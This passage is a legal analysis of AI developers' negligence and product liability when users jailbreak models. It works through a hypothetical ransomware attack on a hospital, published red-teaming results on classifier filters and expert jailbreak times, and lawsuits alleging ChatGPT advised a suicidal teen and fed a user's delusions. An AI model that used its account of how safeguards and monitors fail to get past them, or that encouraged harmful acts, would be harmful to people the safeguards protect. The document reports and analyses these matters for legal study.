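Jurors would do better to compare the model as sold with the same model plus the additional safeguard, weighing one hospital's losses against the convenience that users would have lost to the safeguard. If they instead weigh those losses against the benefits of the whole model, the developer will nearly always win, because millions of people use the model for ordinary work.

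The instruction also creates a problem for the patient in variant A, in which the developer had known of the jailbreak for six weeks. Jurors must ask whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". That works for a car, which leaves the factory once, but a developer can change a closed model any day. If manufacture means the model's release, which came before anyone had found the jailbreak, the six weeks may not count at all. The patient would have to argue that each update creates a new product, or that the developer had duties after the sale. Sharkey emphasizes that manufacturers have such duties, but the one she cites from the Restatement is a duty to warn. A negligence claim avoids the problem because a jury can ask whether a careful company would have waited six weeks.

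### The argument that the model was defective

The patient's case for a design defect has four premises:

1. Safeguards are part of the model's design.
2. The developer could foresee that people would attack them.
3. A safer design was feasible.
4. Without that design, the model was unreasonably dangerous.

The developer could first argue that safeguards are not part of the design. Ramakrishnan points out that training is an automated search, so a developer discovers a model's weights more than it designs them. Some safeguards are employees who review suspicious accounts, who are not part of what the user is sold. He also imagines a separate model that checks the outputs of all the developer's other models but sends nothing back to them, and that monitor would be hard to call a component of the product.

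The patient can reply that the product is the whole system that the customer uses, including its refusal training and filters. *Garcia* gives this argument some support. Conway was willing to treat a model as one component of a larger product, and she let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had substantially helped build its technology into the app. Chambers describes the ruling as part of a trend toward judging software by its function and design. The patient's reply covers defects in the filters, but it doesn't cover an employee who ignored a filter's alert about the extortionist's account, because in that case the filter worked as designed.

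Foreseeability is easier to establish. The patient needs to show only that attacks of this kind were foreseeable, even though the developer could not predict every jailbreak and had no warning of this one in variant B. A company that pays testers to look for jailbreaks expects other people to look for them too. The developer can still argue that the user's crime relieves it of responsibility, but that argument concerns causation, not whether the design was defective.

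Sharkey would take foreseeability further, drawing on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a maker of turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that other companies added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the model on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is only partial, because the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and no model requires a jailbreak to work.

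An alternative design only has to be safer than the developer's, so the patient can argue that one was feasible even though testers have found weaknesses in every model they have tried. Similarly, no company can build a car in which nobody dies, but jurors can still ask whether a stronger fuel tank would have prevented a particular fire. The patient would need to name a safeguard, such as one that a competitor already used, and show that it would probably have stopped this user. His lack of skill helps her, because a safeguard that forced him to find his own jailbreak might have defeated him even if an expert could have got past it in forty hours. Her difficulty is that he might have found a second jailbreak posted elsewhere.

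Whether the model was unreasonably dangerous depends largely on how much the extra safeguard would have hindered honest users. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5, for example, blocked harmless programming tasks and legitimate biology work. Ransomware is a narrower subject than biology, so blocking requests about it should hinder fewer people, though staff who defend hospitals also need to study how it works. Jurors would need figures on how many harmless requests the safeguard would have blocked, and the developer is most likely to have them.

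These rules could also reward a developer for having no safeguards. Under the consumer expectations test, a model advertised as unrestricted meets its buyers' expectations when it writes ransomware. A developer that advertises safeguards leads buyers to expect them to work, so a jailbreak is more likely to make its model count as defective.

The risk-utility test usually avoids this result. Refusal training is an obvious and feasible alternative, so the seller of an unrestricted model would have to justify leaving it out. The seller might reply that an unrestricted model is a different kind of product, for customers who do not want refusals. This reply is weak, since the restricted and unrestricted models may be the same apart from the safeguards, and the people at risk never chose between them. If a judge accepted it, though, the patient would have to show that the product should not be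 on the market at all. Ramakrishnan notes that courts generally reach that conclusion only about products with very low social value, a category that would exclude most general-purpose models.

### Whether product liability suits AI models

Sharkey, one of the best-known advocates of product liability for AI, argues that product liability law developed in response to new technology. In the nineteenth century, people injured by a product could generally sue only the seller they bought it from. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let drivers sue a car's manufacturer as well as the dealer. Mass production later led judges to adopt strict liability for defective products. Sharkey thinks software used by millions raises the same concerns, and that courts should classify AI as a product, whether or not it is tangible, because it can do harm on such a large scale.

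She also expects lawsuits to bring out information. Regulators approve a drug on the basis of trials, but many of its risks appear only when a wider population takes it, and the threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. She would like a similar arrangement for AI, with regulation before release and lawsuits afterward. Ramakrishnan, however, warns that lawsuits discourage such investigation. He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for other dangerous products, because regulators often press the makers of those products to test them.

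Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability covers only products that a company has sold or distributed commercially. It therefore excludes harm from models that are stolen before release, used only inside the company or lent to outside testers. The hospital's attacker was an ordinary customer, so this limit matters little in that case, but it matters more if a developer gives its model's weights away with no commercial motive.

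Another objection is that jurors who hear about an alternative design may overlook how the company behaved. If the developer tested too little before release, or had too few people reviewing alerts, its fault lies in its procedures, and asking jurors to redesign the model is a roundabout way of asking whether the company was careful. Sharkey considers the focus on products an advantage because outsiders often can't see developers' practices. In an earlier article, which Ramakrishnan quotes, she argued that plaintiffs can use a developer's choices about data and testing as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks the design question will distort what those choices mean.

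Each of them is right about part of the evidence on jailbreaks. Outsiders can attack a closed model and record how long it takes to jailbreak without seeing internal documents, which supports Sharkey's preference for examining the product. But they need the company's records to find out what the developer did with a jailbreak report during the six weeks in variant A, and the issue is then the developer's conduct.

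A plaintiff who claims both a design defect and negligence also runs the risk that losing the first claim will defeat the second. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing a vehicle after finding that the design had no defect. Ramakrishnan fears that confused reasoning about defects, especially about what consumers expect, could affect the negligence claim in the same way. He compares AI developers to carmakers, who often favor the safety of passengers over that of pedestrians. A legal test built around consumers might similarly encourage AI developers to favor the safety of their users over that of people harmed by misuse.

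Some scholars doubt that courts should examine the engineering. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued in 2019 that lawsuits over self-driving cars would become costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can look at accident rates and company policies without understanding every part of the machine, just as they judge a careless driver without studying his brain. The patient could likewise present the rate at which testers got past the safeguards. Abraham and Rabin's concern does not favor product liability over negligence, because proving a reasonable alternative design also requires extensive engineering evidence.

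Ramakrishnan says product liability might be justified for a few kinds of egregious behavior, such as endorsing a user's plainly psychotic delusions. For a jailbreak, product liability probably adds less to negligence than its reputation suggests, because the risk-utility test is much the same as a test of reasonable care. The patient would gain most clearly in a state like California, where the developer would have to prove that its design was worth the risk.

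### Whether a successful jailbreak is a malfunction

Under the malfunction doctrine, plaintiffs in many states can prove a defect without explaining it. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the failure itself is evidence that the car was defective. The doctrine resembles an older negligence rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which applies to accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless.

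Ramakrishnan proposes letting some plaintiffs in negligence suits over AI reach a jury without other proof of carelessness, which would extend this doctrine to those suits. The jury could still find for the developer. He aims partly to make up for a shortage of expert witnesses. Former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the organizations that test models, some probably still own shares in those companies, and the organizations rely on the companies for access. He suggests defining a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation held by the model's user or third parties.

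A jailbreak fits neither definition well. A programmer who knowingly wrote ransomware for an extortionist would be committing a crime, but one deceived about its purpose generally would not. Whether the model malfunctioned would then depend on whether the jailbreak worked by deception. Ramakrishnan describes a user who tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon. He says the model's conduct may have met the standard of reasonable care, and that the developer could still be at fault for failing to monitor the account. He uses the example to show that liability for a model's own wrongs cannot replace liability for the developer's negligence, but it also suggests that a jailbreak alone is not necessarily a malfunction.

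His other definition has the advantage of including third parties, so the patient's expectations would count. She could fairly expect a commercial model not to write ransomware on request. It is much less clear that she could expect it to resist every expert who spent a week attacking it.

Existing product doctrine has a similar limit. Under the Restatement (Third), a court may infer a defect from an incident only if that kind of incident ordinarily results from a defect and something else was not the sole cause. Brakes on a new car rarely fail unless something is wrong with them, but a model's safeguards can fail even when the developer has done everything anyone knows how to do, because somebody is working to defeat them.

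The difficulty of finding the jailbreak is therefore better evidence than its success. If the expert who posted it had found it in ten minutes, a jury could reasonably infer that the developer had barely tested its safeguards. The forty hours in variant B do not support that inference, so the patient would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

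## What reasonable care against jailbreaks requires

To win a negligence claim over the hospital attack, the patient has to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and this developer did not. She cannot simply argue that a careful developer would have prevented every jailbreak, because testers have found weaknesses even in the best-protected systems. Courts assess how much protection was reasonable by weighing costs against risks, looking at what other companies do, and consulting statutes and published standards.

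### How courts judge care

The best-known cost-benefit test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

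B < P × L

P × L is the expected harm. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss is an expected harm of $5 million a year, so a precaution that removes the whole risk is worth taking if it costs less than that per year. Most precautions only reduce the risk, so a court should compare their cost with the reduction in expected harm. Jurors rarely hear the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about cost and risk.

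Hand also wrote the leading opinion on industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Working radios would have brought them weather warnings, but few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

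In a jailbreak case, industry custom would probably help plaintiffs more than developers. If competitors already screen their models' answers, the precaution is evidently feasible and affordable. A developer that doesn't screen answers still has to explain why, even if no competitor screens them either. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so custom is what a few potential defendants have chosen to do.

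According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat breaking a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. They add that courts give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry safety standards. There have been few such standards for jailbreaks. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues urged researchers to publish benchmarks of attacks and defenses, partly so that standards of care could develop. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

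### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures on one type of filter, the classifier, which is a trained model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trained its first classifiers. The researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The output classifier checks an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway.

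Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, and they spent an estimated 4,700 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

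The researchers then built a version that used less computing power, designed to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are much more attractive, but they come from a prepared set of attacks, not from people spending thousands of hours trying to defeat the system, as they had with the prototype.

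Later attackers did break filters of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found four universal jailbreaks, taking an average of 27 hours for each. The researchers built three successors to the filters and tested them with eight weapons questions. They counted a weakness as serious if an attack got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

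| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs little to run because it first looks for warning signs in calculations the main model is already doing, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate filter. If the older filters added about as much to running costs as the 2025 version did, the final system adds less than 1%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

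A plaintiff could use these figures to argue that the standard of care should rise quickly. A filter that added a quarter to running costs in early 2025 might have been too expensive for some products, but that excuse was much weaker a year later. But the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product and cover only questions about weapons, so they do not establish how well a filter would stop ransomware. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also does not prove that none exists. The paid testers found none in the third system in the table, but experts outside that program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

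Published results can mislead when the attackers do not adapt to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer that relied on a defense's published score without running its own attacks against the defense would therefore have a weak claim to have taken reasonable care.

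Government testers have measured the robustness of a model's safeguards by how long an expert needs to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly available universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the second, an expert had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

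Much of this variation is within developers' control. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort and money a company put into its defenses seemed to matter most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a researcher from the institute said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' took about five hours. A developer whose model took 30 minutes would find it hard to argue that no better defenses were available. But the institute found that a single model can be well defended against biological misuse and much weaker elsewhere, so the hospital's lawyers would need figures specific to hacking.

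The Decoder reported in 2026 that the institute's testers had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, the testers also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the testers reported.

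OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. These results do not show whether OpenAI's models are more robust than Anthropic's, because the two companies used different questions and measures of success.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But Penligent writes that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking tests.

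The burden on honest users is harder to measure than the cost of computing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than earlier models' safeguards did, and acknowledges that they can inconvenience harmless users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which reduces the burden. In difficult biology tests of the models without their filters, Sol wrongly refused about 1% of harmless requests, down from 8% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous requests, up from 4.2%. An overall refusal rate can hide the burden on particular users, because even a filter that refuses one request in two thousand may stop much of a hospital security team's work.

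### Working the formula

A hypothetical developer can choose among three levels of safeguards. All figures are in millions of dollars a year. Expected harm means the harm that jailbreak users are likely to do to other people.

| Level | Developer's spending | Value lost to users through refusals | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Better | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Strongest | 12 | 18 | 8 |

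Moving from basic to better costs $8 million and prevents $25 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would do it. Moving from better to strongest costs $20 million ($2 million in spending and $18 million in lost value to users) and prevents only $7 million of expected harm, so the formula does not require it, even though it would make the model safer.

Jurors should consider each additional safeguard separately. If a plaintiff's lawyer compares the strongest level directly with the basic one, the strongest level would seem to be required, because it costs $28 million more and prevents $32 million of harm. But the better level already prevents $25 million of that harm for $8 million, so moving from there to the strongest level costs another $20 million and prevents only $7 million more.

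The result also depends on counting what users lose when the model refuses their requests. If jurors looked only at the developer's spending, the strongest level would cost an extra $2 million and prevent $7 million of harm, and the developer would seem careless for not adopting it. Jurors would see the injured patient at trial but not the users, so the developer would have to present good evidence of the users' losses.

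If every harm figure were three times as large, as it might be for help with biological weapons, the strongest level would prevent $21 million of harm for $20 million, and the developer should adopt it. The developer should also adopt it if more accurate filters cut the users' loss from $18 million to $4 million. Reasonable care can therefore require stricter safeguards for more dangerous subjects, and stricter safeguards over time as filters improve.

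### Applying the formula to variants A and B

In variant A, the developer had known of the jailbreak for six weeks when the extortionist used it. If the developer had paid for the better level of safeguards, but the public jailbreak made them no more effective than the basic level, expected harm would have risen from $15 million to $40 million a year. That adds about $2.9 million over six weeks. A repair that cost less than that, including the value lost by blocking harmless requests, would have been worth making at once.

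Even if the developer needed six weeks to build a precise repair, it could have switched to the strongest filters in the meantime. Over six weeks, that would have cost about $2.3 million in spending and lost value to users. If those filters stopped the jailbreak, they would have prevented about $3.7 million of expected harm. Very strict filters can thus be reasonable as a temporary measure even when they would be excessive if used all year.

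Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that six weeks is slow. Repairing the safeguards and getting the export controls lifted took 18 days, by the dates in its announcement. But Anthropic's best model was offline at the time, so it had an unusually strong reason to hurry. A developer that receives hundreds of reports also has to prioritize them. It would have a reasonable defense if it had spent the six weeks on more dangerous jailbreaks, but a weak one if nobody had read the report.

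In variant B, the jailbreak was new, and an expert had needed forty hours to find it. That is longer than the British testers reported for GPT-5.5 and for the better-defended of their two biology models, though experts and tests vary. If the developer had the better level of safeguards, the patient could not win by arguing that it should have had the strongest. If the developer had only the basic level, it was careless, but she would still have to prove that the better level would have stopped the attack.

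The forty hours do not excuse everything that happened afterward, because once the expert posted the jailbreak, the extortionist could use it in minutes. The patient could ask whether the developer looked for newly posted jailbreaks, and whether it should have noticed a customer with no technical background asking for one piece of ransomware after another. The answers would depend on how long the jailbreak had been public and what the account records contained.

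### What a workable standard could measure

A useful standard of reasonable care would measure how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat, how quickly the developer repairs them and how well it watches for misuse. Requiring models to have no jailbreaks would be less useful, because every developer would fail and the standard could not distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

Attacker effort is the most direct measure, but the number of hours means little by itself. A standard would have to specify the subject, the testers' skill, the tools they could use and how much help counts as success. It would also have to let testers adapt to the defense, for the reason Nasr, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. Attacks can also be automated. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and a criminal running similar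 tools on a smaller scale might need little of his own time. The cost of an attack in dollars may therefore become a better measure than expert hours.

No single measure of resistance to jailbreaks is likely to be enough to show reasonable care. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested had almost the same rate of serious weaknesses per attempt, but testers took less time on average to find them in one than in the other. A developer that could choose its measure after an attack would choose the one that made its system look safer.

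Jailbreaks also differ in what they allow. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets attackers do that their existing tools don't, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily criminals can find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The developer can raise the final rating above the calculated score but cannot lower it.

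Such a scale would help developers decide which repairs are urgent, but it might underrate the jailbreak in the hospital case. It scores jailbreaks highest on capability if they produce expert-level work or speed up experts considerably, and lower if they help only novices. The extortionist was a novice, and novice-level help was enough to close a hospital. The jailbreak would rate as more severe on the other measures, since it was public and took no skill to use. Developers and outsiders may also disagree about the facts. Kovacs reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest was public information. An independent tester would be better placed to settle such disagreements.

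Speed of repair is easier to measure because a report and a repair both have dates. A repair should count as complete only when someone has confirmed that it works on the system customers use. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, it also checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked. Outside confirmation is more persuasive. SecurityBrief reports that, according to Anthropic, a government testing center tested both the old and the revised protections for Fable 5. The British testers, however, could not confirm OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 because the version they received had a configuration problem.

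Configuration errors are a good basis for a negligence claim because they have little to do with the limits of the science. During Anthropic's test of its prototype filters, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a mistake in the software around the filter, which let users receive a short stretch of text after the filter had flagged it. A careful company would test for such mistakes, and jurors could understand one without knowing how a model works.

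Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses. OpenAI expects serious hacking to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so a developer may have many chances to notice a pattern even if each request looks harmless. The company scans for such patterns across conversations, and Astra is more cautious with accounts that seem risky. A court could ask whether an alert went off, how soon someone read it and what that person did. Neither side could answer those questions without logs. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended in 2018 that developers build systems with later investigations in mind, including suitable logs.

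Account checks can also reduce the losses that strict safeguards impose on honest users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use. If a hospital's security staff can prove who they are and get the less restricted form, strict filters on the general version interfere less with their work. In the invented table, that would reduce the $18 million loss and might make the strongest level reasonable. However, some honest users cannot or will not identify themselves, so the checks would not help them.

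Ransomware is relatively easy for a standard to cover. Anthropic puts it in the category that Fable 5's filters should always block, because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, but treats analyzing existing malware as harmless. Searching for vulnerabilities is harder to classify because attackers and defenders do much the same work. A developer that let its model write ransomware could point to fewer legitimate users than one that let its model search for vulnerabilities.

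### Whether juries can judge this

Jurors with no technical training would have to decide whether a filter was good enough, after hearing about a patient injured in the attack. They might treat the attack as proof that the safeguards were bad, even if an attack had seemed very unlikely when the developer chose them. Different juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer would then have trouble knowing in advance what the law required, and might add refusals just to look careful.

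Ramakrishnan's reply about self-driving cars also applies here, because jurors can compare ten minutes with seven hours without understanding how a filter works. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care people took in building it. That would give jurors something more concrete to examine than a company's assurances. Test results from before the attack would also limit hindsight bias, because they record what the developer knew when it made its choices.

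More seriously, nobody can calculate the expected harm from jailbreaks with much confidence, because serious attacks are rare and victims may never learn that a model helped. Although close cases would remain unpredictable, jurors often need only a rough estimate. With the table's invented figures, moving from basic to better would still be worthwhile if the true harm were a third of the estimate, because it would prevent about $8.3 million of harm for $8 million.

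Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in letting courts judge each case after harm occurs, because regulators may not keep up with a fast-changing technology. But they acknowledge that lawsuits can take years and that most settle, so few produce rulings that can guide developers. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to tort law. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for tort claims, also wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. Such a body could set the testing conditions and publish the results, and jurors could then decide whether a developer had responded reasonably to them.

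## The user's wrongdoing and the developer's share of the cause

Even if the developer in the hospital case was careless, the patient has to show that its carelessness was both a but-for cause and a proximate cause of her injury. The developer will say that the extortionist caused the injury, since he chose to attack a hospital, broke the law and violated the terms he had accepted.

### Whether better safeguards would have changed anything

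Under the but-for test, a court compares what happened with what would probably have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, not with what would have happened if the model had never existed. In a civil case, the patient must therefore prove it is more likely than not that reasonable safeguards would have kept this user from getting the ransomware and that the hospital would then have stayed open.

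Some careless developers escape liability because their carelessness made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a filter was so weak that anyone could have defeated it in ten minutes, but the extortionist used a jailbreak that would have defeated the best filters available. A careful developer's model would have given him the same program.

Chat logs are often the best evidence of a model's part in the harm. For example, investigators can compare the model's answers with a program found on a hospital's computers. It is harder to show that a model influenced someone's decision to act. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the English prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot encouraged him, and the judge found that this was part of the reason he acted. In a tort suit, jurors would also have to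 consider whether he would have gone ahead anyway.

### When a crime ends the first party's responsibility

A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that the law treats as ending the first party's responsibility. Judges used to treat most deliberate crimes as superseding causes. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline ran into a street from a derailed tank car, and a man struck a match that ignited it. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

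Modern courts usually hold that if a defendant's conduct was careless because it exposed people to a certain kind of crime, a crime of that kind does not end the defendant's responsibility. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains this rule. The Restatement (Third) reaches much the same result by limiting liability to harms that come from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The landlord in *Kline*, for instance, could not escape liability by blaming the assailant, because the risk of assaults was the reason to guard the building.

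*Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003) shows the limit of the rule. A tire failure left a young woman stranded at night, and a man found her there and murdered her. Nebraska's highest court held that the makers of the car and the tire were not liable for her death. A bad tire is dangerous because it can cause a crash, and the murder had little to do with that danger.

The hospital case is closer to *Kline*. A developer trains its model to refuse requests for ransomware because criminals would otherwise use the model to extort people, so extortion is the harm to expect if the developer does that training carelessly. The developer can still argue to a jury that the user's crime was a superseding cause, and some judges remain quicker to find one when the later act was a deliberate crime. But the argument is weak when the developer's precaution was supposed to stop criminals.

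### Why a safeguard is evidence of foresight

The plaintiff has to prove that the misuse was foreseeable, and the safeguard itself is evidence that it was. A developer that trains a model to refuse ransomware requests expects some people to make them. The developer's test reports and terms of use are further evidence, since a company forbids users to bypass its safeguards only if it thinks they might try. Ramakrishnan notes that leading developers publicly pledged to reduce severe misuse, including in commitments to the White House in 2023.

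This gives a company with no safeguards little advantage over a conscientious one. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have anticipated, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying that a well-known risk never occurred to it. The conscientious company can also present the same safeguard as evidence that it took care. And the rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, so a developer can improve its filter after the attack without giving the patient an admission of fault.

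A safeguard is evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse it addresses, but not other misuses. Ramakrishnan points out that a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that its misuses are harder to foresee and to insure against than those of a model built for one task. He imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers, and he finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely because its model made this possible. A refusal to write ransomware would not prove that the developer had foreseen the email scheme. Even where misuse is foreseeable, the plaintiff has to show that the developer responded to the risk carelessly.

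### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defense

The best-known dispute over a user who got past safeguards concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. They brought claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them prove that a safer design was feasible.

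In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and blamed, at least in part, Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Adam's parents say in their own complaint that he got around some of those measures, so the two sides mainly disagree about how that affects OpenAI's liability.

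OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was shifting blame onto a teenager for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*.

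Under California's standard jury instruction, a product seller who raises the misuse defense has to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the seller could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms make that difficult to prove because they forbid the use that the company calls unforeseeable. The 100 referrals could help either side, since a jury might see a product that kept urging a boy to get help, or one that detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation.

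OpenAI can also use the terms to argue that Adam shared the fault, which could reduce the award. That argument is weaker against a child, because courts usually compare a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age, and a child can generally cancel a contract.

Some users bear most of the responsibility for what they do with an answer. Ramakrishnan describes a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases about suicide with it, and then uses what he learned to end his life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay without proof of fault. The Raines' case is different if, as they allege, the model could detect that the user was a child in danger.

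No jury has heard the case yet. In February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a new judge took over. Adam's father had opposed joining them, while OpenAI had supported it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits of this kind in October.

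### When the victim is a stranger

A victim who never used the model didn't agree to any terms or misuse anything, so the developer can't reduce her award by pointing to her own conduct. The developer's only argument from misuse is that someone else's crime was a superseding cause. But she may have to prove that the developer owed her a duty, which a customer can do more easily.

One set of deaths has produced a suit of each kind. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and that case is one of the eleven now joined with *Raine*. His estate sued in federal court. Both suits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one. He refused in April 2026, writing that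 whether ChatGPT caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the suits make similar legal claims but focus on different deaths.

The suit over the Florida State University shooting was also brought by someone with no relationship to the developer. Vandana Joshi alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm, CyberScoop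 reports. Asking when a building is busy is ordinary by itself, so whether OpenAI could have known his plans probably depends on what else he had told ChatGPT.

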